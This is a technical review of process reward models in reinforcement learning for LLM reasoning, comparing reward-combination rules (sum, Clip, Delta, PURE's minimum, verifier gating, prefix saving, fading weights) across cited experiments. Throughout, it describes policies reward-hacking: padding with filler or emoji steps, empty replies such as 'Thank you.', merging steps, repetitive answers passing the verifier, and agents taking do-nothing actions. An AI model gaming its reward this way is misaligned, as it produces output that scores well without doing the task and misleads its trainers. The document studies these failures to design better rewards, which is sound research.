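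An experiment on intermediate rewards needs more than a comparison with the untrained model. A dense reward produces an update for nearly every group, while an outcome reward on hard problems produces hardly any, so part of the difference could come from updating the model at all. A random reward with the same frequency and spread would test this, as would a second model family. Fu and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and report no random-reward control. They do compare point matching with a judge that rates each segment's correctness, which is a partial control because the judge also supplies dense rewards. Training with the judge's rewards reached 8.0% on the longest GSM-Infinite problems and 0.9% on the near-impossible ones, compared with 19.1% and 3.5% for point matching, so the content of the reward mattered as well as its density.

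## Why summed step rewards produce padding and empty answers

The case for denser rewards holds only if the policy with the most step reward also solves the most problems. Summing the scores of a process reward model (PRM) can make this false. If every acceptable step earns up to 1, a solution with five useful steps at 0.95 each earns 4.75, while a response with forty trivial steps at 0.9 each earns 36. Adding a reward of 5 for a correct answer raises the first total only to 9.75, and six more trivial steps would add 5.4, which is more than the reward for solving the problem.

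Limiting the reward for extra steps reduces padding, but if extra steps can only lower the total reward, training favors very short responses.

### A policy that learned to pad

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. They labeled the PRM's training data using eight continuations per step, as *Math-Shepherd* does.

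Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one epoch (one pass through the training problems) and fell further in later epochs.

Responses grew longer and contained many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy began with "Understand pattern." and "Find known numbers." and ended with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The return was 146.42. Each step can earn at most 1, so the response had more than 140 steps.

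The opening steps of this response scored 0.93 to 0.98. They contain no error and leave the problem as solvable as before, so the high scores are consistent with how the training data were labeled. Late steps such as "Step nothing." scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score increases the sum. A more accurate PRM would therefore have removed the incentive to pad only if it scored useless steps at zero or below.

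Gao and colleagues also examined simpler corrections. Dividing each score by the number of steps turns the total into an average, which rises whenever the policy repeats a step that scores above average. Another option is to subtract $c$ times the step's position from each step's score. With $c = 0.01$ and filler steps that score 0.8, adding steps raises the total until step 80. With $c = 0.1$, it stops raising the total at step 8, but a useful ninth step that scores 0.9 also adds nothing.

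They tested these corrections on artificially padded solutions. The length penalty could still favor the padded version when the padding was nonsense steps at the end, a repeated middle step or a repeated final sentence. Averaging failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough. In training, they also standardized the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but this only delayed the decline.

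### Clip and Delta on one padded solution

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that keep the total bounded. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each PRM score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

Most steps then earn zero, and only steps that score below the threshold earn a negative reward. Delta instead pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. For a solution with $K$ steps,

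$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

The last step earns no step reward because the reward for the answer already covers it.

Suppose a policy solves 17 × 24 correctly but inserts three filler steps, and the threshold is 0.9. The table shows the return from each step under each rule, excluding the reward for the correct answer.

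| Step | PRM score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.95 | 5.20 | −0.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2. 17 × 4 = 68 | 0.90 | 4.25 | −0.3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3. "Let us continue." | 0.80 | 3.35 | −0.3 | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| 4. "Let us continue." | 0.80 | 2.55 | −0.2 | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| 5. "We are ready." | 0.80 | 1.75 | −0.1 | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| 6. 340 + 68 = 408 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

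Without the filler, the plain sum would be 2.80, so padding adds 2.40. Under Clip, padding lowers the total from 0 to −0.3, but steps 1 and 2 are also penalized for the filler that comes after them. Delta gives a total of 0.95 with or without the filler. Applying Clip and then Delta penalizes only the filler steps.

The MATH ablation reports accuracy in two columns: greedy, where the model always picks its most probable token, and sampled, where it draws tokens at random from its distribution.

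| Added to the reward for correct answers | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Score from a learned outcome model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Standardized PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Standardized PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

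Both rules prevented the collapse, but their benefit over rewarding answers alone was small. The best greedy result was 0.86 points higher, or 43 of 5,000 test problems, and Gao and colleagues do not report how much results varied across repeated runs. They compared the combined rule with the answer reward on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the difference in greedy accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points. Sampled accuracy improved on every model, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so the more consistent effect was to make correct answers more likely.

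### Why Delta is bounded but not potential-based

Delta resembles potential-based shaping because its rewards are differences that telescope. From step $k$ onward, every later score cancels, and Gao and colleagues prove that the return is

$$G_k = \alpha\, r_k + R \quad \text{for } k < K,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on step rewards and $R$ is the reward for the answer. This can never exceed $\alpha + R$, however many steps follow.

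Delta changes the average update because the return from each step includes that step's own score, which depends on the policy's choice. With potential-based shaping, the return from a step is instead $R$ minus a baseline that the step cannot affect.

The difference comes from timing. If the potential is the negative of the PRM score, potential-based shaping gives a reward of $r_k - r_{k+1}$ when the policy writes step $k+1$. Delta assigns the same reward to step $k$, so the reward for step $k$ depends on step $k+1$. The update for step $k+1$ doesn't include that reward, because a step's return includes only rewards from that step onward. In effect, Delta trains the policy to raise each step's own score and the chance of a correct answer.

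Gao and colleagues gave step rewards a weight of 1 and the answer reward a weight of 5. With these weights, a change that raises a step's score by 0.6 but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points changes the expected return by $0.6 - 0.5 = +0.1$, so training would favor it. A PRM that overrates a bad step can therefore still train the policy to produce that step, although the error cannot grow with the length of the response.

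Delta alone also slightly rewards the policy for postponing the answer. After step 2 in the example, finishing at once would give a return of 5. Writing a filler step first would give 5.8 if the answer is still correct, because every step's return includes its own score except the last step's. Clipping the scores before applying Delta lowers the 5.8 to 4.9, which is less than the return for finishing at once. This may be one reason the combination did best, though Gao and colleagues report that training with Delta alone was also stable.

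### PURE: credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch between two uses of PRMs. When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin it. In reinforcement learning they add the scores instead. The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, PURE, trains the policy to maximize the expected minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return from step $t$ is

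$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one get the worst score, because they led to it. Later steps get zero, because they cannot change the minimum.

To use this with ordinary training code, which adds up rewards, PURE transforms each score first:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

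The fraction is a softmax, a set of positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step, and the sum of the transformed rewards approaches the lowest score. At any temperature, the sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the highest one.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a real nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution, and the rest carry it out with mistakes. The table gives the returns they report for the sum and for $T = 1$, and those the formula gives at $T = 0.1$, which they used in training.

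| Step | PRM score | Sum | PURE, $T = 1$ | PURE, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
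| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Training on the summed rewards makes the planning steps more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. A response that stopped after step 3 would earn 2.71, slightly more than the 2.54 for the full response. PURE makes every step less likely, as a reward based on the final answer would.

This works only at a low temperature. At $T = 1$, adding forty filler steps that score 0.9 to this failed response would raise its total from −0.14 to +0.54. At $T = 0.1$, the same steps would barely change it. The temperature ablation is less informative than it should be. It covers training with both PRM scores and true answers, but its scores for $T = 0.1$ are identical on all five benchmarks to those Cheng and colleagues report elsewhere for training with the PRM alone.

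### Results with sums, the minimum and some true answers

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, then trained policies on about 8,000 MATH problems with 512 rollouts per training step. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding true answers for some of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

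With the minimum of the step rewards in place of their sum, training remained stable over 200 training steps. Runs that used PRM scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs rewarded only for correct answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. But with the PRM as the only reward, hacking began at training step 270, when the PRM reward rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone and consider it inevitable.

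They then added a reward of 1 for a correct answer on a random 10% of the problems. The remaining 90% still had only PRM scores. Training was about as stable as with true answers on every problem, and the benchmark averages were higher:

| Model | Before training | PRM only | True answers only | PRM plus 10% true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
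| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The 53.3% depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the mixed reward scored 82.5%, while the other two rewards each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead over true answers alone is 0.6 points, compared with 5 points on all five. For the other two models, the lead on those four benchmarks is about 3.5 points. All the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show how the PRM-only runs ended.

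Worst-step credit also has a drawback for reasoning models, which often correct their own mistakes. Suppose a policy solving 17 × 24 writes 17 × 4 = 78 and then corrects it to 68. Under the minimum, the wrong line sets the score for the whole response, and the correction gets a return of zero. The policy therefore gains nothing by fixing the mistake unless the problem comes with a known correct answer.

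### Three ways to exploit the step scores

Cheng and colleagues observed three types of reward hacking. In one, which they attribute to summed scores, the policy plans a solution but doesn't carry it out. For example, when asked to compute a trigonometric expression, a policy wrote seven steps under separate headings. It named identities and proposed to apply them, but never calculated a value.

In other runs the policy put its entire solution into a single step. The trainer separated steps at blank lines, so the policy learned to stop writing them. This happened because the baseline subtracted the other responses' average reward per step at every step. Suppose two responses each have a total PRM reward of 0.8, and this average is 0.2. A response with two steps gets $0.8 - 0.4 = +0.4$, while one with eight steps gets $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$. Cheng and colleagues removed this dependence on the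 number of steps by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length.

The most common failure with the PRM alone was a response with no reasoning. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returned nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and the PRM has no information that the response will end there.

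The minimum also favors such responses, because adding a step can lower a minimum but never raise it. If each step of a sound solution has a 95% chance of scoring above 0.9, every step scores above 0.9 in 77% of five-step solutions but only 36% of twenty-step ones. In the complex-number example, a response that stopped after the planning steps would have a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70. The minimum therefore rewards stopping early even more than the sum does. The PRM-only runs may have lasted until step 270 because the policy rarely wrote such short responses at first, so it had little chance to learn that they received high rewards.

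Clip has a similar bias, since a response without any low-scoring step gets the maximum reward of zero. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer to any problem also received a reward of 5, which an empty response could not earn.

### Repetitive answers that the verifier marked correct

Training can collapse even when the reward includes a check for correct answers. In one run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the PRM's share of the mixed reward doubled. For 360 steps, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did not harm training. At step 361, some responses that the verifier marked correct were also highly repetitive or reached the length limit. By step 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed. The trainer made one update per step, so this change took at most five updates.

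A response can be correct but truncated if the model states the answer and then repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The verifier checks only the answer, so training makes the repetition more likely along with the solution. Cheng and colleagues call these responses pseudo-positive. If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, their length also gives them more influence than shorter responses.

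Cheng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving these responses a reward of zero. They detected repetition by comparing the text that follows every pair of positions in the response and measuring how far it matched. This did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the measure missed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that PRMs should learn to recognize such patterns, since the existing training data contain no examples of them.

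Because the fix failed, the cause of the collapse is still partly uncertain. Pseudo-positive responses could still have caused it if the detector missed the repetition. But wrong responses also became longer and more repetitive after step 361, so the policy may already have been deteriorating when the first pseudo-positive responses appeared. Model size may also matter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes early experiments in which models with 7 and 16 billion parameters tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, while larger models improved substantially.

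### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining it takes additional resources and complicates the training process.

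DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages did not justify the extra computation. It used rule-based rewards for correct answers and for format to train R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone. It added that its failed attempts do not prove that PRMs cannot work.

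Clip, Delta and PURE mainly address the concern about hacking. They show that one severe form of it came from summing step scores, so the collapse of a run that used summed scores is weak evidence about PRMs in general. PURE also shows that a PRM can speed up learning before hacking begins. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report how DeepSeek combined its step scores, so it is unclear whether a bounded rule would have changed the paper's conclusion.

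This reply may not hold for longer training runs. PURE's policy began to hack the PRM after 270 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with both using 512 rollouts per step. A reward that works for a few hundred steps could therefore still fail in a run of DeepSeek's size. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards, which are also learned, only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to hacking.

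The bounded rules do not resolve the other two objections. In PURE, the policy used blank lines to exploit the definition of a step, which supports the first objection. PURE also relied on a large set of human labels, which are expensive to extend to other subjects.

### Reruns and newer evidence

Two surveys agree that summing step rewards causes reward hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a few high-scoring steps can compensate for a wrong one. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn more generally that every additional shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

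Later experiments were less favorable to PURE's remedy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reran PURE's code on the same three policy models, with three random seeds per setting and a new PRM trained on the same human labels. Even with the minimum in place of the sum, the policies collapsed into empty or extremely short responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around step 30, Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 50 steps, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model after several hundred.

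Using true answers on 10% of the problems did not prevent hacking in any of the three models. In one comparison on the smallest model, hacking began earlier with true answers than without them. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same weights and learning rate for the mixed reward as PURE, but built their PRM on a different model with 14 billion parameters. The stability of PURE's original runs may therefore have depended on its particular PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a larger share of true answers or different weights might help.

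Gadetsky and colleagues train their own PRM without human labels or known answers. They give a language model several solutions with the steps marked right or wrong, and use the probabilities it assigns to these marks to measure how plausible a proposed location for the first error is. They train the PRM to choose plausible locations. With this PRM as the only source of reward, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed all 532 training steps without signs of hacking. The smaller one averaged about 4 points higher on three benchmarks than when it was trained with true answers.

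Qwen2.5-7B still learned to exploit it after about 100 training steps. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, the policy correctly split the equation into two cases and stopped there, scoring 0.99. Another reasoning step could lower the minimum but not raise it, so the policy had no incentive to continue.

To find out why the label-free PRM was more robust, Gadetsky and colleagues used it to label the original solutions, then trained another PRM on these labels by the ordinary supervised method. A policy trained with this second PRM wrote complete solutions as a single long step instead of producing empty responses. This suggests that the pattern of labels affects which exploit a policy finds. A PRM's accuracy is also a poor guide to its safety as a reward, since the more robust label-free PRM may locate errors less accurately than the best supervised ones.

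Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with a PRM as the only reward. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. With a PRM that estimates the chance of success, they scored each response by its last step, and the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With a PRM that detects the first error, they scored each response by its lowest step score, and the policy wrote short texts that avoided errors because they had almost no content. The two PRMs differ in more than the scoring rule, but the second result matches the empty answers in the other experiments.

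Agents that use tools can fail in a similar way. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) adds step rewards to GRPO for a video-editing agent. With a fixed weight on the step rewards, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. After update 30, the step reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. It also kept some behaviors that the step rewards had encouraged, such as longer reasoning and more frequent reflection.

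## Tying step rewards to the final answer

Capping the step reward limits what a policy can gain by exploiting a process reward model (PRM), but the policy can still collect that reward on rollouts that end in a wrong answer. PURE addressed this by including true answers on 10% of problems. Other methods use the final answer to determine which rollouts or steps the PRM can affect, or phase the PRM out before the policy learns to exploit it.

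### Gating by the verifier

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout fails. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a PRM for those groups and no others. If a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, its advantages are those of plain GRPO. If every rollout is wrong, step $j$ of rollout $i$ gets

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k},$$

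where $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM score of step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group.

The PRM's influence shrinks as the policy improves. With VeriGate's groups of eight rollouts, all eight fail 92% of the time on a problem the policy solves in 1% of attempts, 43% of the time at a 10% success rate, and 6% at 30%.

The ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model compares VeriGate's step credit with a reward that gives the whole rollout the product of its step scores. Each is tested with and without the gate. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

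| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, all groups | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, gated | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, all groups | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, gated | 27.8% |

The gate mattered more than the form of the step reward. The gain over GRPO was only 3.0 points, and more than two thirds of it came from one benchmark, AMC. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12% because they average relative changes. By that measure, solving one more AIME problem out of 30 counts as a 50% gain for the larger model.

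They also prove that the advantages stay the same if a policy shifts or rescales every $c_{i,j}$ in a group equally. Padding a rollout with extra steps does not have this uniform effect. Suppose two failed rollouts have two and six steps, and every step scores 0.8. The first step gets an advantage of −0.58 in the short rollout and +1.73 in the long one. VeriGate therefore still rewards extra steps, but only in groups without a correct answer.

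Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, rewards good reasoning only in rollouts whose program passes the tests, so polished reasoning that leads to a program that fails them earns no extra reward. The reasoning score therefore only distinguishes between successful rollouts. If only one rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO's normalization cancels the extra reward, so rewards of 1.8, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 0 and 0.

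### Problems the model never solves

Posterior-GRPO's gate withholds step rewards on problems the model never solves, where the outcome reward gives no guidance either. VeriGate avoids this by using the PRM on exactly those problems, but the PRM is also least reliable there. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on a harder dataset, where many correct solutions got low scores.

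After one epoch of GRPO, the smaller model still failed 2,969 MATH problems on every attempt. In training on these problems alone, the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with GRPO, with the product of step scores and with VeriGate. The PRM gave the policy a signal, but the policy did not learn to solve the problems.

Accuracy on the six benchmarks nevertheless averaged 24.7% after VeriGate training and 14.9% after GRPO. The VeriGate policy may have learned something from its failures that helps on easier problems. But the comparison omits the untrained model, so GRPO may simply have made the model worse. Plain GRPO on the full MATH training set did just as well as VeriGate, at 24.8%.

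Fu and colleagues made more progress on near-impossible problems by checking rollouts against milestones from a reference solution. Rewarding steps even when the final answer is wrong may therefore help on hard problems only if the step signal is accurate on those problems.

### Sparing the steps before the first error

VeriGate also leaves a problem in mixed groups, where a wrong rollout gets a negative advantage on every token, including a sound opening. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a PRM only to find the first error in each wrong rollout, which they take to be the first step that scores below 0.8. Each token then gets

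$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}(\bar A_1, \dots, \bar A_G), \qquad A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ comes before the error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar A_i$ is the average of $A_{i,t}$ over the rollout's tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

In a hypothetical group of three rollouts, each has four steps of equal length. X is correct, Y makes its first error at step 3, and Z is wrong from the start. In a second group, another rollout like Z replaces X, so every rollout fails. In both groups, the PRM gives each correct step 0.9 and every other step 0.2. Prefix saving does not divide by the standard deviation, so only the signs are comparable between methods.

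| Steps | GRPO and VeriGate, X in group | Prefix saving, X in group | GRPO, all fail | VeriGate, all fail | Prefix saving, all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, all four | +1.41 | +0.58 | – | – | – |
| Y, steps 1 and 2 | −0.71 | +0.08 | 0 | +2.76, +1.13 | +0.42 |
| Y, steps 3 and 4 | −0.71 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.50, −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Z, all four | −0.71 | −0.42 | 0 | +0.23, −0.14, −0.50, −0.86 | −0.08 |

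When X is in the group, only prefix saving avoids penalizing Y's sound opening. VeriGate strongly rewards that opening if every rollout fails but penalizes it if another rollout succeeds. It also gives Z's mistaken first step a small positive credit, because an early step has more later scores added to its credit than a late step does.

Prefix saving can still penalize a good opening if most of the group is correct. In a group of two correct rollouts and Y, the baseline is 0.75, so Y's first two steps get −0.25. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant that sets such negative values to zero.

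A larger weight $\alpha$ shrinks the difference in credit between promising openings and poor ones. If a correct opening leads to success with probability $q$, its average credit before subtracting the baseline is $q + (1-q)\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha)q$. The credit for openings that succeed 80% and 20% of the time differs by 0.6 under the outcome reward, by 0.3 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and by 0.06 at $\alpha = 0.9$. In training, average accuracy was about the same for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's 33.7%.

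### Results and weaknesses of prefix saving

The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Prefix saving leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO without that division.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | Prefix saving | Prefix saving, negative prefix credit set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 34.7% |
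| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

Liu and colleagues recommend the variant in the last column for more capable models and the original for base models. They base this choice on the same benchmarks, which favors their method. The gain over GRPO without division is 1.0 to 1.5 points with the better variant for each model and 0.2 to 0.7 points with the worse one.

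The method also let both base models solve more problems when given repeated attempts. On AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model's chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. This fits the idea that not penalizing good opening steps preserves different ways of reaching a solution.

Direct evidence that these openings are valuable is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues found eight AIME problems that a model failed in 32 attempts but solved when it continued from the correct opening of one of those attempts. They sampled 32 continuations from each opening, so a problem could get about 1,000 more attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has an 85% chance of failing 32 independent attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The extra attempts alone could explain much of the result.

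The PRM does not have to locate the first error exactly in every solution. Placing it too early leaves some sound steps unprotected but does not protect any wrong ones. Placing it too late is harmful because it protects wrong steps. On wrong solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark with annotated first errors, the PRM found the exact step 63% of the time and placed the error too late 7% of the time.

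The policy, which was instructed to number its steps, also learned to exploit the reward by splitting them into many small ones. If a large step contains an error near its end, splitting it moves most of its text in front of the error and so into the rewarded prefix. A corrected rule leaves the last part of the prefix unrewarded, up to a length equal to the prompt's. On one algebra problem, a policy trained without the correction used 26 steps, while one trained with it used four. The correction also raised the smaller base model's average from 34.4% to 35.4%.

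### Fading the step reward out

A trainer can also use step rewards early in training and then remove them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* does this for a video-editing agent, with the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the GRPO advantage and $r_{i,t}$ is a judge model's score for turn $t$. The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ cover the scores for the same turn across all rollouts of the task.

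The fixed-weight run, in which the outcome reward eventually fell, used $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout. In the fading run, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then followed $0.5\,[1-(u-20)/10]^3$, where $u$ is the update number. It fell to 0.06 by update 25 and zero by update 30.

| Measure after 50 updates | Outcome reward only | Fixed weight | Fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all tasks | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
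| Score on the longest tasks | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Turns per rollout | 45 | 82 | 57 |
| Rollouts cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the longest tasks, in which the agent edits sound and transitions. The untrained agent's rollouts mixed good and bad turns much more on these tasks than on the others, so GRPO's single advantage per rollout reflected less reliably which turns had helped.

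The experiment does not establish that fading out step rewards is the best remedy. The schedule was based on when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so another task or judge might need different timing. The study also did not try a smaller constant weight, which would have shown whether the problem was using step rewards late in training or weighting them too heavily.

VeriGate fades out the PRM's step reward separately for each problem, depending on whether the policy solves it. A fixed schedule removes the step reward for all problems at once, including those the policy still cannot solve.

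### Adding a step judgment to the advantage

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, keep the step term throughout training. They use a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and ask it whether each step of an agent's attempt made progress. If the answer for step $k$ of rollout $i$ is $p_{i,k}$, the advantage becomes

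$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. The lower limit of 0.1 prevents tiny differences between scores from becoming large credits.

The decision model is given the attempt's outcome, so its scores have some connection to whether the attempt succeeded. But the outcome does not limit the step term. If half the group succeeds, each successful rollout has a GRPO advantage of +1, and with $w = 1$, a step in one of those rollouts with a standardized score of −1.5 has a total advantage of −0.5. Fan and colleagues state that the term is not potential-based shaping and can change what the policy converges to.

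The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Success rose from 66.3% with GRPO to 90.0% with the step-reward term on ALFWorld, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. In ALFWorld rooms not seen in training, success rose from 63.7% to 92.9%. Scoring the steps cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run.

The content of the judgments mattered. In an ablation on ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule that scored an action 1 if it was valid, had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step, and 0 otherwise. After 60 iterations, the success rate was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. The agent trained with the rule had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

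Even good step scores can mislead the agent if the trainer compares different kinds of steps with each other. Before training on WebShop, the agent usually bought the wrong product, so its purchases scored only 0.08 on average. Searches averaged 0.46, and the mean for all steps was 0.20. If the trainer subtracted that mean and divided by a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical purchase would get −0.6 and a typical search +1.3. The agent would learn to search instead of buying, although it cannot succeed without a purchase. In pilot runs, agents trained this way did buy less.

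Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. The step credits for each kind of action then sum to zero within a group, and the outcome reward determines how often the agent should buy.

The video-editing agent may have had a similar problem. Its judge gave +1 for discovering useful information and 0 for routine file operations. Saving a finished result could therefore earn less than inspecting the footage again, which would help explain why the agent kept working until it hit a limit.

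### What a single training run can show

In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to answer questions about videos and to cite the frame and region behind each reasoning step. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required format. They added a process reward, weighted by $w$, for steps that cite the right region, steps that the answer depends on, and steps that match a reference solution in content and order.

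They compared $w = 0$ with $w = 0.5$, and also tried assigning the process reward to individual steps. Across two to three seeds, no version changed accuracy or the quality of the citations by more than the variation between seeds. (A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data.)

Scores can vary widely between random seeds. On questions asking for explanations, one model fine-tuned on example solutions before any reinforcement learning scored 64.8% with one seed and 69.7% with another. In a different setup, three reinforcement learning runs without process rewards all scored within about 0.1 points of 87.0% on a broader set of questions. Noise therefore has to be measured for each setup and each test.

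If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and two identical methods will differ by at least 2.8 points about one time in twenty. Averaging three runs of each method lowers that threshold to 1.6 points.

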